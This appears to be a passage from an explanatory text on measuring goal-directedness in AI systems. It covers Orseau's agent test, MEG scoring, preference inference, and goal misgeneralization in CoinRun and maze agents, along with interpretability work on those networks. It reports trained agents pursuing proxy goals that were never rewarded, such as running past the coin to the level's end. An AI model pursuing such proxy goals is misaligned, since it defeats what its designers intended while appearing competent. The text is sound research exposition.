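The triangle's indirect path to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta balloon. It took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to one (a natural log of 11.49). The blue balloon was hard to reach, and few devices would have ended up there, whereas a fairly simple device could also have followed the direct path to the magenta balloon.

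In another test the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, as Baker's aliens did, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. Both calculations used the same movements and differed only in what counted as pursuing a goal.

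They also had the triangle move at random for 100 steps. The device hypothesis scored 141.64 and the agent hypothesis 144.11, which gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But giving all four directions equal chances at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, so one can look likely merely because the other is worse.

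The answer also depends on which devices are in the comparison. Orseau and colleagues discuss counting every possible computer program as a device, with less weight for longer programs. Some of those programs contain a planner, so any agent could be redescribed as a device with a fixed penalty for the planner's length. However long the path became, the agent hypothesis could never lead by more than that penalty. The odds in the maze were lopsided because agents were compared with devices that react only to the next square and their own last move.

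### A reactive network that seems to want to win

The same comparison explains why Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case. As Orseau and colleagues point out, the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is clearly better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

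The third example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. One of its components, the policy network, can choose a move from the current position without looking ahead, and plays at a high level on its own. The network is entirely reactive, like a very elaborate reflex. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of its weights, a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is four words long.

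As with Dennett's chess computer, those four words let a Go player rule out most of the board, though they don't pick out a single move. So the policy network has a goal by Dennett's standard, even though it doesn't calculate what any move will lead to. The blue-shooting robot is just as reactive, but its program is so short that describing it as wanting something saves no effort.

### Scoring a mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time

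In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring how goal-directed a system is, instead of sorting things into agents and devices. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The score measures how strongly this behaviour suggests that cheese is the mouse's goal.

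The calculation starts with a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse could pursue cheese with any degree of skill, so for each average utility it could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. They then choose the policy that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses. This score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), because entropy is a measure of randomness.

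In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the mouse makes it, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the real mouse does.

For this mouse, the best predictor is a policy that also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

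0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A guesser who gives each direction a probability of one half gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, so it would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chose at random would score 0.

The score also measures evidence. If the mouse heads for the cheese in 16 out of 20 trials, that record is e^(20 × 0.193), or about 47, times as probable if the mouse is pursuing cheese with 80 per cent reliability as it is if the mouse moves at random.

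A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it isn't missing the cheese by accident. Similarly, a student who gets all fifty questions wrong in a true-or-false test evidently knows the answers. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign in front of the score whenever the system does worse than chance.

A system always scores 0 for something it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does affects the weather, no amount of sunshine is evidence that the mouse wants sun.

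MEG compares the goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau's method compares it with simple rules. MEG therefore can't distinguish a goal from a reliable reflex. A mouse built to turn towards whichever nostril smells more cheese would get the full 0.69, as would a mouse with a map of the corridor and a plan.

A low score is ambiguous as well, because the mouse may want cheese badly but have a blocked nose. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, so they gave their language model standard tests of ability before judging how purposefully it moved. They also altered the grid without making the task harder or easier, to see whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. Tom Everitt and others have proposed measuring an agent's abilities and then comparing what it does with the best it could have done.

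### Why an easier goal scores lower

MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in CliffWorld, a game on a grid four squares high and ten wide. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each move, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the player one square further up. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on the cliff, and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

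The first experiment tested policies that made a random move some fraction of the time. The score for the game's own reward was 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves, 0.2 with 50 per cent, and almost zero above that. Even 2.4 is low compared with the 37.8 scored in the second experiment by a policy that played perfectly for a single goal square. The randomness of the errors probably explains much of the gap. The predicting policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, but a player that errs at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else.

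In the second experiment the player always played as well as possible, and MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four. The score dropped from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. The player was no less competent at the easier versions, but many more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

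The researchers also had a neural network search for the highest-scoring utility function. Its score stayed between 32 and 36 as the goal got easier. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour just as well and was harder to satisfy by luck. This narrow goal scored higher even though the researchers had calculated the policy for the wide one. The goal with the highest score is therefore not always the one that produced the behaviour.

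The search doesn't always find the best candidate. With a single goal square, it found a utility function that scored 34.3 on average, while the game's actual reward scored 37.8.

If a system's actions can affect one outcome only through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one, provided that both scores allow any utility function over those outcomes. Suppose the mouse's movements affect how hungry its young will be tonight only through whether it gets the cheese. Then the mouse will score at least as high for getting cheese as for feeding its young, even if it would ignore the cheese if it had no young.

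Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system is not enough. The computation may also be impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a less demanding method. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random goal and solving for it than from picking a policy at random, and they train a classifier to estimate this. In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did so less often.

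Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned language models on maths problems, some on every word of the text and some on a single word chosen at random. They treated the second kind of training as a stand-in for pursuing a distant goal. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart from their internal activity, and it still worked on models trained on a different set of problems. It evidently detected a difference in how the models were trained, but showing that this is a difference in goals requires a further argument.

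Rajcic and Søgaard got a negative result from a similar test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. They took this as support for their doubts about looking for goals inside a system. But the classifiers were given raw weights, not activity, and networks with very different weights can behave alike.

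### A utility function for any behaviour

Every system that behaves maximises some utility function. We can construct one by assigning a value of 1 to the action the system takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. A chess grandmaster maximises the function built from her own moves, and a stone maximises the function that assigns 1 to lying still.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions. It can reward the mouse for getting cheese, but not for turning left. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so measuring how strongly it aims at its own text would be pointless. One would have to choose an effect of the text, such as whether the reader buys a product.

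*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that another obvious remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work for people because they make mistakes. The paper splits the explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

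Suppose Anna beats strangers at chess but loses every game to her small son. The natural explanation is that she wants to beat strangers, wants her son to win, and is good at getting what she wants. But perhaps she wants to lose to strangers and beat her son, and always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The second explanation reverses both what she wants (the reward) and how she acts on it (the planner), so it predicts exactly the same moves. It is almost as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

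Some explanations are even emptier. Anna may want nothing, with a planner that ignores wants and just produces her behaviour. She may want only to do whatever she does, with a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each moment. Or she may want only to avoid doing whatever she does, with a planner that takes the least rewarding action at each moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any explanation of Anna's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The empty explanations contain little else, so they are always among the shortest. A sensible explanation also has to separate her preferences from her errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of their offers would have to specify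 how strong that effect was for chocolate and for wine, and hence what each buyer would have paid without it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes sensible explanations longer than empty ones. They do prove their results about the empty and reversed explanations, for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short.

More observation wouldn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They think observers also need assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which behaviour alone can't supply. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. Dennett's intentional stance includes assumptions of this kind. Someone who takes it treats Anna as roughly rational, and so never considers that she might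 be expertly working against her own goals.

The rival explanations give the same prediction for every move Anna will ever make, so we don't need to choose between them to predict her next one. The choice matters to someone who wants to help her, because a chess coach who accepted the reversed explanation would teach her to lose to strangers.

### A known goal that doesn't settle what happens next

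Real observers see a system in some situations and have to guess what it will do in others, but measures like MEG apply only to the situations the system actually gets into. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer about a system's behaviour in new situations. It makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the system's goal is known, that the system always does what it believes will best achieve that goal, and that its beliefs about what its actions do in the original environment are correct.

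Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart, and two of the types naturally have good blood pressure. A works for two types and B works for three, and the AI knows all the relevant success rates. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

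Which drug the AI prescribes depends on what it believes would happen to the other three types if their blood pressure were good, which it has never seen. Two sets of beliefs fit all its experience equally well. Under the first, B would now work for four types and A for only one, so the AI would prescribe B. Under the second, A would work for four and B for two, so it would prescribe A. The AI wants patients to recover in both cases. As with the farmer's fox, we need to know what the AI believes, as well as what it wants, to tell what it will do.

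Sometimes behaviour does rule out a choice. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and among those 90, B would cure 80 and A would cure 30. The second drug changes only the other ten. Even if the AI believes B would fail all ten and A would cure them all, it still expects 80 cures from B and 40 from A, so we can be sure it won't prescribe A. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can exclude a choice in this way. Excluding one is generally easier if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further.

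If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but not what, no past record can rule out any choice. The limits also loosen if the AI pursues a proxy goal, such as its own idea of recovery instead of the test result its designers had in mind. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who assumes nothing about how the two are related can infer nothing about the new environment. If the AI's idea of recovery is met at least 90 per cent of the time when the test shows recovery, some limits remain, though weaker ones.

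### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure how well a goal explains behaviour. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing it does can get it cheese, so it scores zero however hard it looks. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse goes. Random movement then does as well as any strategy, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how someone sets up the model.

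MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer to the case where the maze has no cheese. They present MEG as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide, and say that a system may have a goal even when those variables provide no evidence of it. An experimenter who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can test this by putting some in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese for a different kind or offering protein without cheese, but each result leaves more specific descriptions to test. A second mouse in the maze adds another problem, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the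 other will do. Game theorists can model this, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it, rather than a property of the system alone. They accept that the scores can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

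Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, agree that no view of a system is independent of the observer, but draw a less discouraging conclusion. Like Dennett with his lectern, they point out that one can credit even a rock with a goal. To decide whether a system has a goal in any interesting sense, an observer must first choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to consider, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal or adapting to circumstances. They call these choices a reference frame, and hold that any measurement of agency must be relative to one.

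A measurement can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, anyone who takes the mouse's turns as the decisions and getting the cheese as the outcome will calculate 0.19. Someone who chooses the mouse's distance from a sunny window as the outcome may get a different number, but the two results don't contradict each other.

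Abel and colleagues say the choice of frame is arbitrary, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. Predictive power, one of the candidates they mention, would at least exclude the emptiest frames. The colleague with the sunny window can draw the blind and see whether the mouse behaves differently. But a utility function that rewards the mouse for each turn it has already made will fit those turns perfectly and still not predict which way the mouse will go when someone moves the cheese.

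## A game-playing agent that runs past the coin: what CoinRun shows

CoinRun is a video game in which a figure runs and jumps from the far left of a level to collect a coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to test whether programs that learn to play some levels can also play others. Lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies lie in between, and touching any of them ends the level. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin. The level also ends after 1,000 time steps, though a good player needs only 50 to 500.

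A computer generates the levels, so a program can practise on as many as its trainers like. One type of network that practised on 100 levels finished 99 per cent of those but only 67 per cent of new ones, presumably because it had learned particular routes. When the same type of network practised on 16,000 levels, it finished about 98 per cent of both the practice levels and new ones. A network with that much varied practice has a general skill at getting past obstacles.

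However, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour and earned the same reward. If a trained system still heads for the right-hand end when the coin is elsewhere, reaching that end is a proxy goal, an outcome that merely coincided with the rewarded one in training.

### What happened when the coin moved

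Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still jumped gaps and dodged enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to measure whether the coin attracts the agent, because a runner that ignores the coin will often bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin moved. It collected 59.13 per cent of the coins. A program that switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely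 to be luck, but it doesn't show that the coin attracted the agent, because an agent that avoids lava and enemies survives to pass more coins.

A better comparison tests the same agents with the coin visible and invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using CoinRun agents they had trained themselves. The agents earned almost the same reward when they couldn't see the coin, so they were evidently getting their coins by accident. In Langosco's experiments, the agent reached the end without the coin less often than a runner that couldn't see the coin would have, so that agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin.

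The agents learned to go for the coin when its position varied during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, the agents missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

Surprisingly, altering 2 per cent of the levels was enough. If a runner that ignores the coin still collects it in about 55 per cent of the altered levels, it loses less than 1 per cent of the total reward (45 per cent of 2 per cent). Part of the explanation may be that a level with a missed coin continues until time runs out, so these levels took up a disproportionate share of the training.

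Some other games need more exceptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes three maze games in which a proxy goal worked in most levels and failed in the rest. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until it failed in about 10 per cent of the levels. In the third, failure in 1 per cent of the levels was enough to prevent this.

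They also proved that training can fail to correct an agent when only a small share of the levels are exceptions. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and training settles on any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1 per cent of the levels are exceptions, a policy that fails in all of them and nowhere else loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training may well settle on it. The proof shows only that this can happen, and it didn't happen in CoinRun when 2 per cent of the levels were exceptions.

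Their remedy uses a second program to look for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and makes the agent practise those more. In one of the games that had needed exceptions in 10 per cent of levels, this worked with only 1 per cent. But the method depends on knowing the best possible score. In the most complicated game, one version estimated that score badly and did worse than ordinary training.

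### The value estimate and the permeable wall

The network that plays CoinRun has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each move, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. During training, moves that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely. Once trained, the agent selects its moves using only the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from various stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic therefore seemed to assign high value to reaching the end wall.

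To test whether the actor had the same goal, the researchers let the figure run through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the figure was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An agent with the goal of reaching that spot would have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

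The actor's behaviour fits "go right", the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", and neither fits "get the coin". Training did not correct this mismatch because running right always led to the wall, and the wall always had a coin beside it. The actor could rely on the direction and the critic on the wall, and both would be right every time.

The critic's output is a forecast of future reward, so it does not establish that the agent has two goals. The training discounts future reward by 0.1 per cent per step, so a coin worth 10 counts as 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, when it is 100 steps away. An accurate forecast would therefore rise as the figure approached the wall in training, where the coin was, even if no part of the network had the wall as a goal. When the coin is elsewhere, the forecast is wrong, which makes it more like a false expectation than a desire.

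Even so, someone looking for a goal inside this network might well have picked the critic, since its output ranks situations by how good they are, much as a utility function does. They would then have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. The critic's estimate carries information about a target but doesn't affect the agent's moves during play, like the destination copied into a navigator's billing log. If training resumed, the estimates would again help determine which moves became more likely.

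### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call what happened in CoinRun "goal misgeneralization." An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that ran into the first buzzsaw of every new level would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of ability. There was nothing wrong with the reward either, since the agent could get it only by collecting the coin.

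Their formal definition requires that the agent get low reward in the new conditions and that its paths there be, on average, more probable under Orseau's agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

They made this comparison for paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares, not for CoinRun. They generated the paths from rules they had written, without training a network. As in Orseau's maze, a lower score means a better fit.

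| Path | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; path goes to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; path wanders at random unless it meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; path goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization, since the path is clearly directed at something but misses the goal. The third row is a failure of ability. As with Orseau's randomly moving triangle, the device explanation does no better than chance and is favored only because the agent explanation does even worse.

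The formula therefore sorts paths correctly when the researchers already know how they produced them. It might not give as clear an answer for CoinRun, because a device that responded to the whole screen might clear every obstacle and run right, and the CoinRun network could itself be described as such a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments.

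*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they also never define what counts as low reward. It isn't obvious that collecting 59 per cent of coins should count as low when a program moving right at random gets 55.50 per cent and a well-trained agent on ordinary levels gets about 98.

Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition, inspired by Dennett's intentional stance. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal. The system misgeneralizes if, in new conditions, it performs some other task well and could quickly be tuned to perform the intended one. The definition also covers language models. In one example, they showed the model Gopher ten worked sums, each with two unknown quantities whose values had to be requested. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no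 unknowns, it still output a question requesting the value of 6.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes Gopher's goal as asking at least one question before answering. But Gopher could equally be described as copying the form of the examples in its prompt, with no goal of asking anything. The CoinRun agent raises the same doubt about whether its behavior reflects a goal.

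### Is "get to the right-hand end" a goal or a set of reflexes?

The best evidence that the agent has a goal is that it can reach the same outcome in many ways. It jumps gaps, dodges enemies and climbs over boxes, combining these movements to suit levels it has never seen. This fits James's criterion of a fixed end with varying means. Bennett's rule also supports attributing a goal, because the agent responds to many different sights with many different movements that all serve the same outcome.

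The attribution has also passed a fair test. When the wall became permeable, "go to the wall" and "go right" predicted different behavior, and "go right" was correct every time. By contrast, anyone can amend the blue-shooting robot's goal to fit what it has already done. For Dennett, the CoinRun result would be good evidence that the agent wants to go right, though not that it wants to reach the end of the level.

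It is also hard to defend the original goal by saying that the agent wants the coin but believes coins are found only at the right-hand end. Under Dennett's rules, a rational player would notice a coin in plain view. This explanation also wrongly predicts that the agent would stop at the permeable wall and look for the coin there.

On the other reading, the agent has a standing tendency to move right and a collection of responses to whatever is on the screen. A gap ahead triggers a jump, an enemy nearby triggers a dodge, and otherwise the figure runs. Each response helps the agent move right, but only because training kept the responses that led to coins. Right was the correct direction in every training level, so the network didn't need a separate state to represent it. The fruit fly needs such a state because its preferred heading can change.

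Langosco's network also has no memory. It receives one image at a time, centred on the figure and showing only part of the level. At the start, the end of the level isn't in the image, so the network can't be steering by where the end is. Without memory, it also can't keep track of how far the figure has come. But Shah and colleagues gave their agents a memory, and these agents ran past the coin too, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the behaviour.

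Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which their agent reached the end wall and kept jumping up and down against it, with the coin visible behind it. This behavior fits the goal "get to the right-hand end" poorly, because the agent was already there. It fits "go as far right as possible" if the jumps are attempts to get over the wall. It also fits a reflex to jump whenever there is a wall ahead. A person would give up after a few attempts, and even Jennings's *Stentor* changed its reaction when the first one failed. A network without memory can't adjust in this way, because it keeps no record of its earlier jumps.

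But the jumping is weaker evidence for a reflex than it looks. In training, touching the coin ended the level, so the agent never practised being at the end wall without a coin. We may learn little from its behaviour there about what guides it elsewhere.

The same researchers also produced an agent that turned back for the coin. Their method produced two reward functions that fitted the training, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent went back from the wall to fetch the coin, and it collected 71.70 per cent of coins overall. Attributing the goal of getting the coin therefore helps predict this agent's behaviour in a way that it doesn't for the standard agent.

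A different game provides a clearer case of a simple attraction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already held. It seems to have been drawn to the look of keys, whether or not they were useful.

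### What researchers found inside a CoinRun network

Before anyone moved the coin, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the internals of a network trained on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. Like Langosco's network, this one had no memory, which sometimes got the figure killed. In one level, an enemy passing in front of a buzzsaw hid it from view. The figure moved too far to the right in mid-air, and when the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it.

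In one layer of the network, the researchers found patterns of activity that responded to particular objects, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies and walls. They then edited the network's weights to make it blind to some of these objects. With the buzzsaw pattern disabled, buzzsaws killed the figure in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while enemies killed it no more often than before. With the pattern for left-moving enemies disabled, those enemies killed the figure in 4.69 per cent of levels, up from 0.16 per cent, while deaths from buzzsaws barely changed.

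Separate reflexes and a goal would both predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If the agent had separate reflexes, an engineer could remove one and leave the rest working. A goal would predict the same result because the edits removed the network's ability to see something, not its response to it. A person determined to reach the end of the level who couldn't see buzzsaws would also run into them and otherwise play as before.

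The edits also did not fully blind the network to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the character died on them in 32.20 per cent of levels, more often than it did after the edits. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting them.

The critic's estimate depended partly on the coin pattern. Once, the network apparently mistook a yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. Yet when other researchers later moved the coin and ran the same network, it too ignored the coin unless it hit it by accident. A network can thus detect the rewarded object, and even use it to predict success, without going after it.

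Hilton and colleagues did not find a pattern that represented the end of the level as a destination, but their method was suited to finding visible objects, and they could make little sense of the other layers. "Go right" is a very good as-if goal for the CoinRun agent, but nothing found inside the network so far shows that the agent represents this goal.

### A test that would separate the two readings

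The agent has used varied means, but they all take it to the right. James's Romeo does something harder when he turns away from Juliet to find a gap in the wall. Cobbe and colleagues made a harder version of the game, with coins scattered over many platforms, in which a player sometimes has to retrace its steps. Ordinary CoinRun rarely if ever requires this, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would go left in order to get further right.

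An experimenter could test whether the agent has a goal by building levels with a wall too high to jump. A few steps to the left of the wall, in full view, a hole in the floor would lead to a tunnel under it. If the agent only has a tendency to run right and a set of responses to obstacles, it should jump at the wall until time runs out. If it is trying to get as far right as it can, it should go back left and take the tunnel.

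The agent picks its moves partly at random, so it might sometimes wander into the hole. The experimenter would therefore need matching levels in which the tunnel is visibly blocked. If the agent has a goal, it should go left much more often when the tunnel is open, whereas an agent wandering aimlessly should go left equally often in both versions.

Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because the agent might have the goal of going right but be unable to work out the route. To address this, the trainers could train the agent on a few kinds of detour, such as tunnels and ramps, and test it on others. An agent that had learned a separate response to each kind should fail at the new ones. If an agent instead handled many unfamiliar detours, going left only when this opened a way to the right, it would be much harder to describe as a bundle of reflexes.

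The test Kenton and colleagues proposed, changing what an agent's actions do, would not help here. If someone swapped the left and right controls, a fixed network with no memory could not learn of the change, so it would fail regardless of what it was trying to do.

Even the tunnel test would not distinguish between some goals. An agent that took every tunnel might be trying to get as far right as possible or to get past as many walls as possible, and the experimenter would have to build more levels to find out which. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this difficulty of telling a goal from a more finely specified one. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly, and the CoinRun agent does neither.

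### Predicting a proxy goal from the training

Knowing how engineers trained a system might let an observer predict which of two goals it will pursue, even when a million games fit both goals equally well. Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to fetch an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, from small mazes. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

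The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The training had not required orderly choices, since the agents had learned to fetch only one object at a time.

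Agents generally favoured objects that matched the shape of the one they had learned to fetch over objects that matched its colour. After training on a second object, they still favoured features of the first. But agents don't always prefer shape. One of Langosco's agents, trained to find yellow lines, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

Brown and Young then simulated how training would change ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and used the numbers to predict an agent's choices. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training also predicted the choices of agents with two rounds. This gives an observer grounds to predict what an agent will do before conditions change.

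The ten numbers could be the strengths of an agent's desires, or just the strengths with which shapes and colours attract it, as light attracts Braitenberg's vehicles. The simulation works equally well either way. The mazes offer better evidence of desires, because an agent often has to move away from a cross to reach it.

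## A Sokoban network and a language model: looking for the goal inside

Nobody has found a represented goal inside a CoinRun agent, but the search has been more successful in another network trained by the researchers who moved the coin. This network controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes continues towards the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what determines where the mouse goes and looked for a representation of the cheese inside the network.

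The researchers first watched the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The three were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the distance from the fork to the cheese along the passages, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the distance along the passages, although a mouse that was working out how far to walk would not need it. The sight of cheese nearby seems to attract the mouse, as light attracts Braitenberg's vehicles.

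About halfway through the network, information passes through 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers are at the cheese's location and move when the cheese moves. To check that the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with those recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They then raised just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

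This redirection works only up to a point, and it works best for squares near the route to the top right corner, where the mouse tends to go anyway. To measure it, the researchers took the geometric mean, an average suited to quantities that multiply, of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a square. Over all the squares in mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must track cheese in other ways too.

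The cheese channels seem to meet the criterion for a represented goal, because they carry information about a target, are separate from the later layers that choose the move, and redirect the mouse when changed. But they may record only where the cheese is. If someone moved the railway station on a satellite navigator's map, the car would end up somewhere new, although its destination would still be the station. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's usual effect on the network often amounted to hiding the cheese from it. To show that a state represents the mouse's goal, an experimenter would have to make the mouse pursue something else while its record of the cheese's location stayed the same. The fly experiments came closer to this, because they separated the direction the fly was facing from the direction it was trying to face.

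### A Sokoban player with no planner built in

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Playing well requires working out what a push will lead to before making it.

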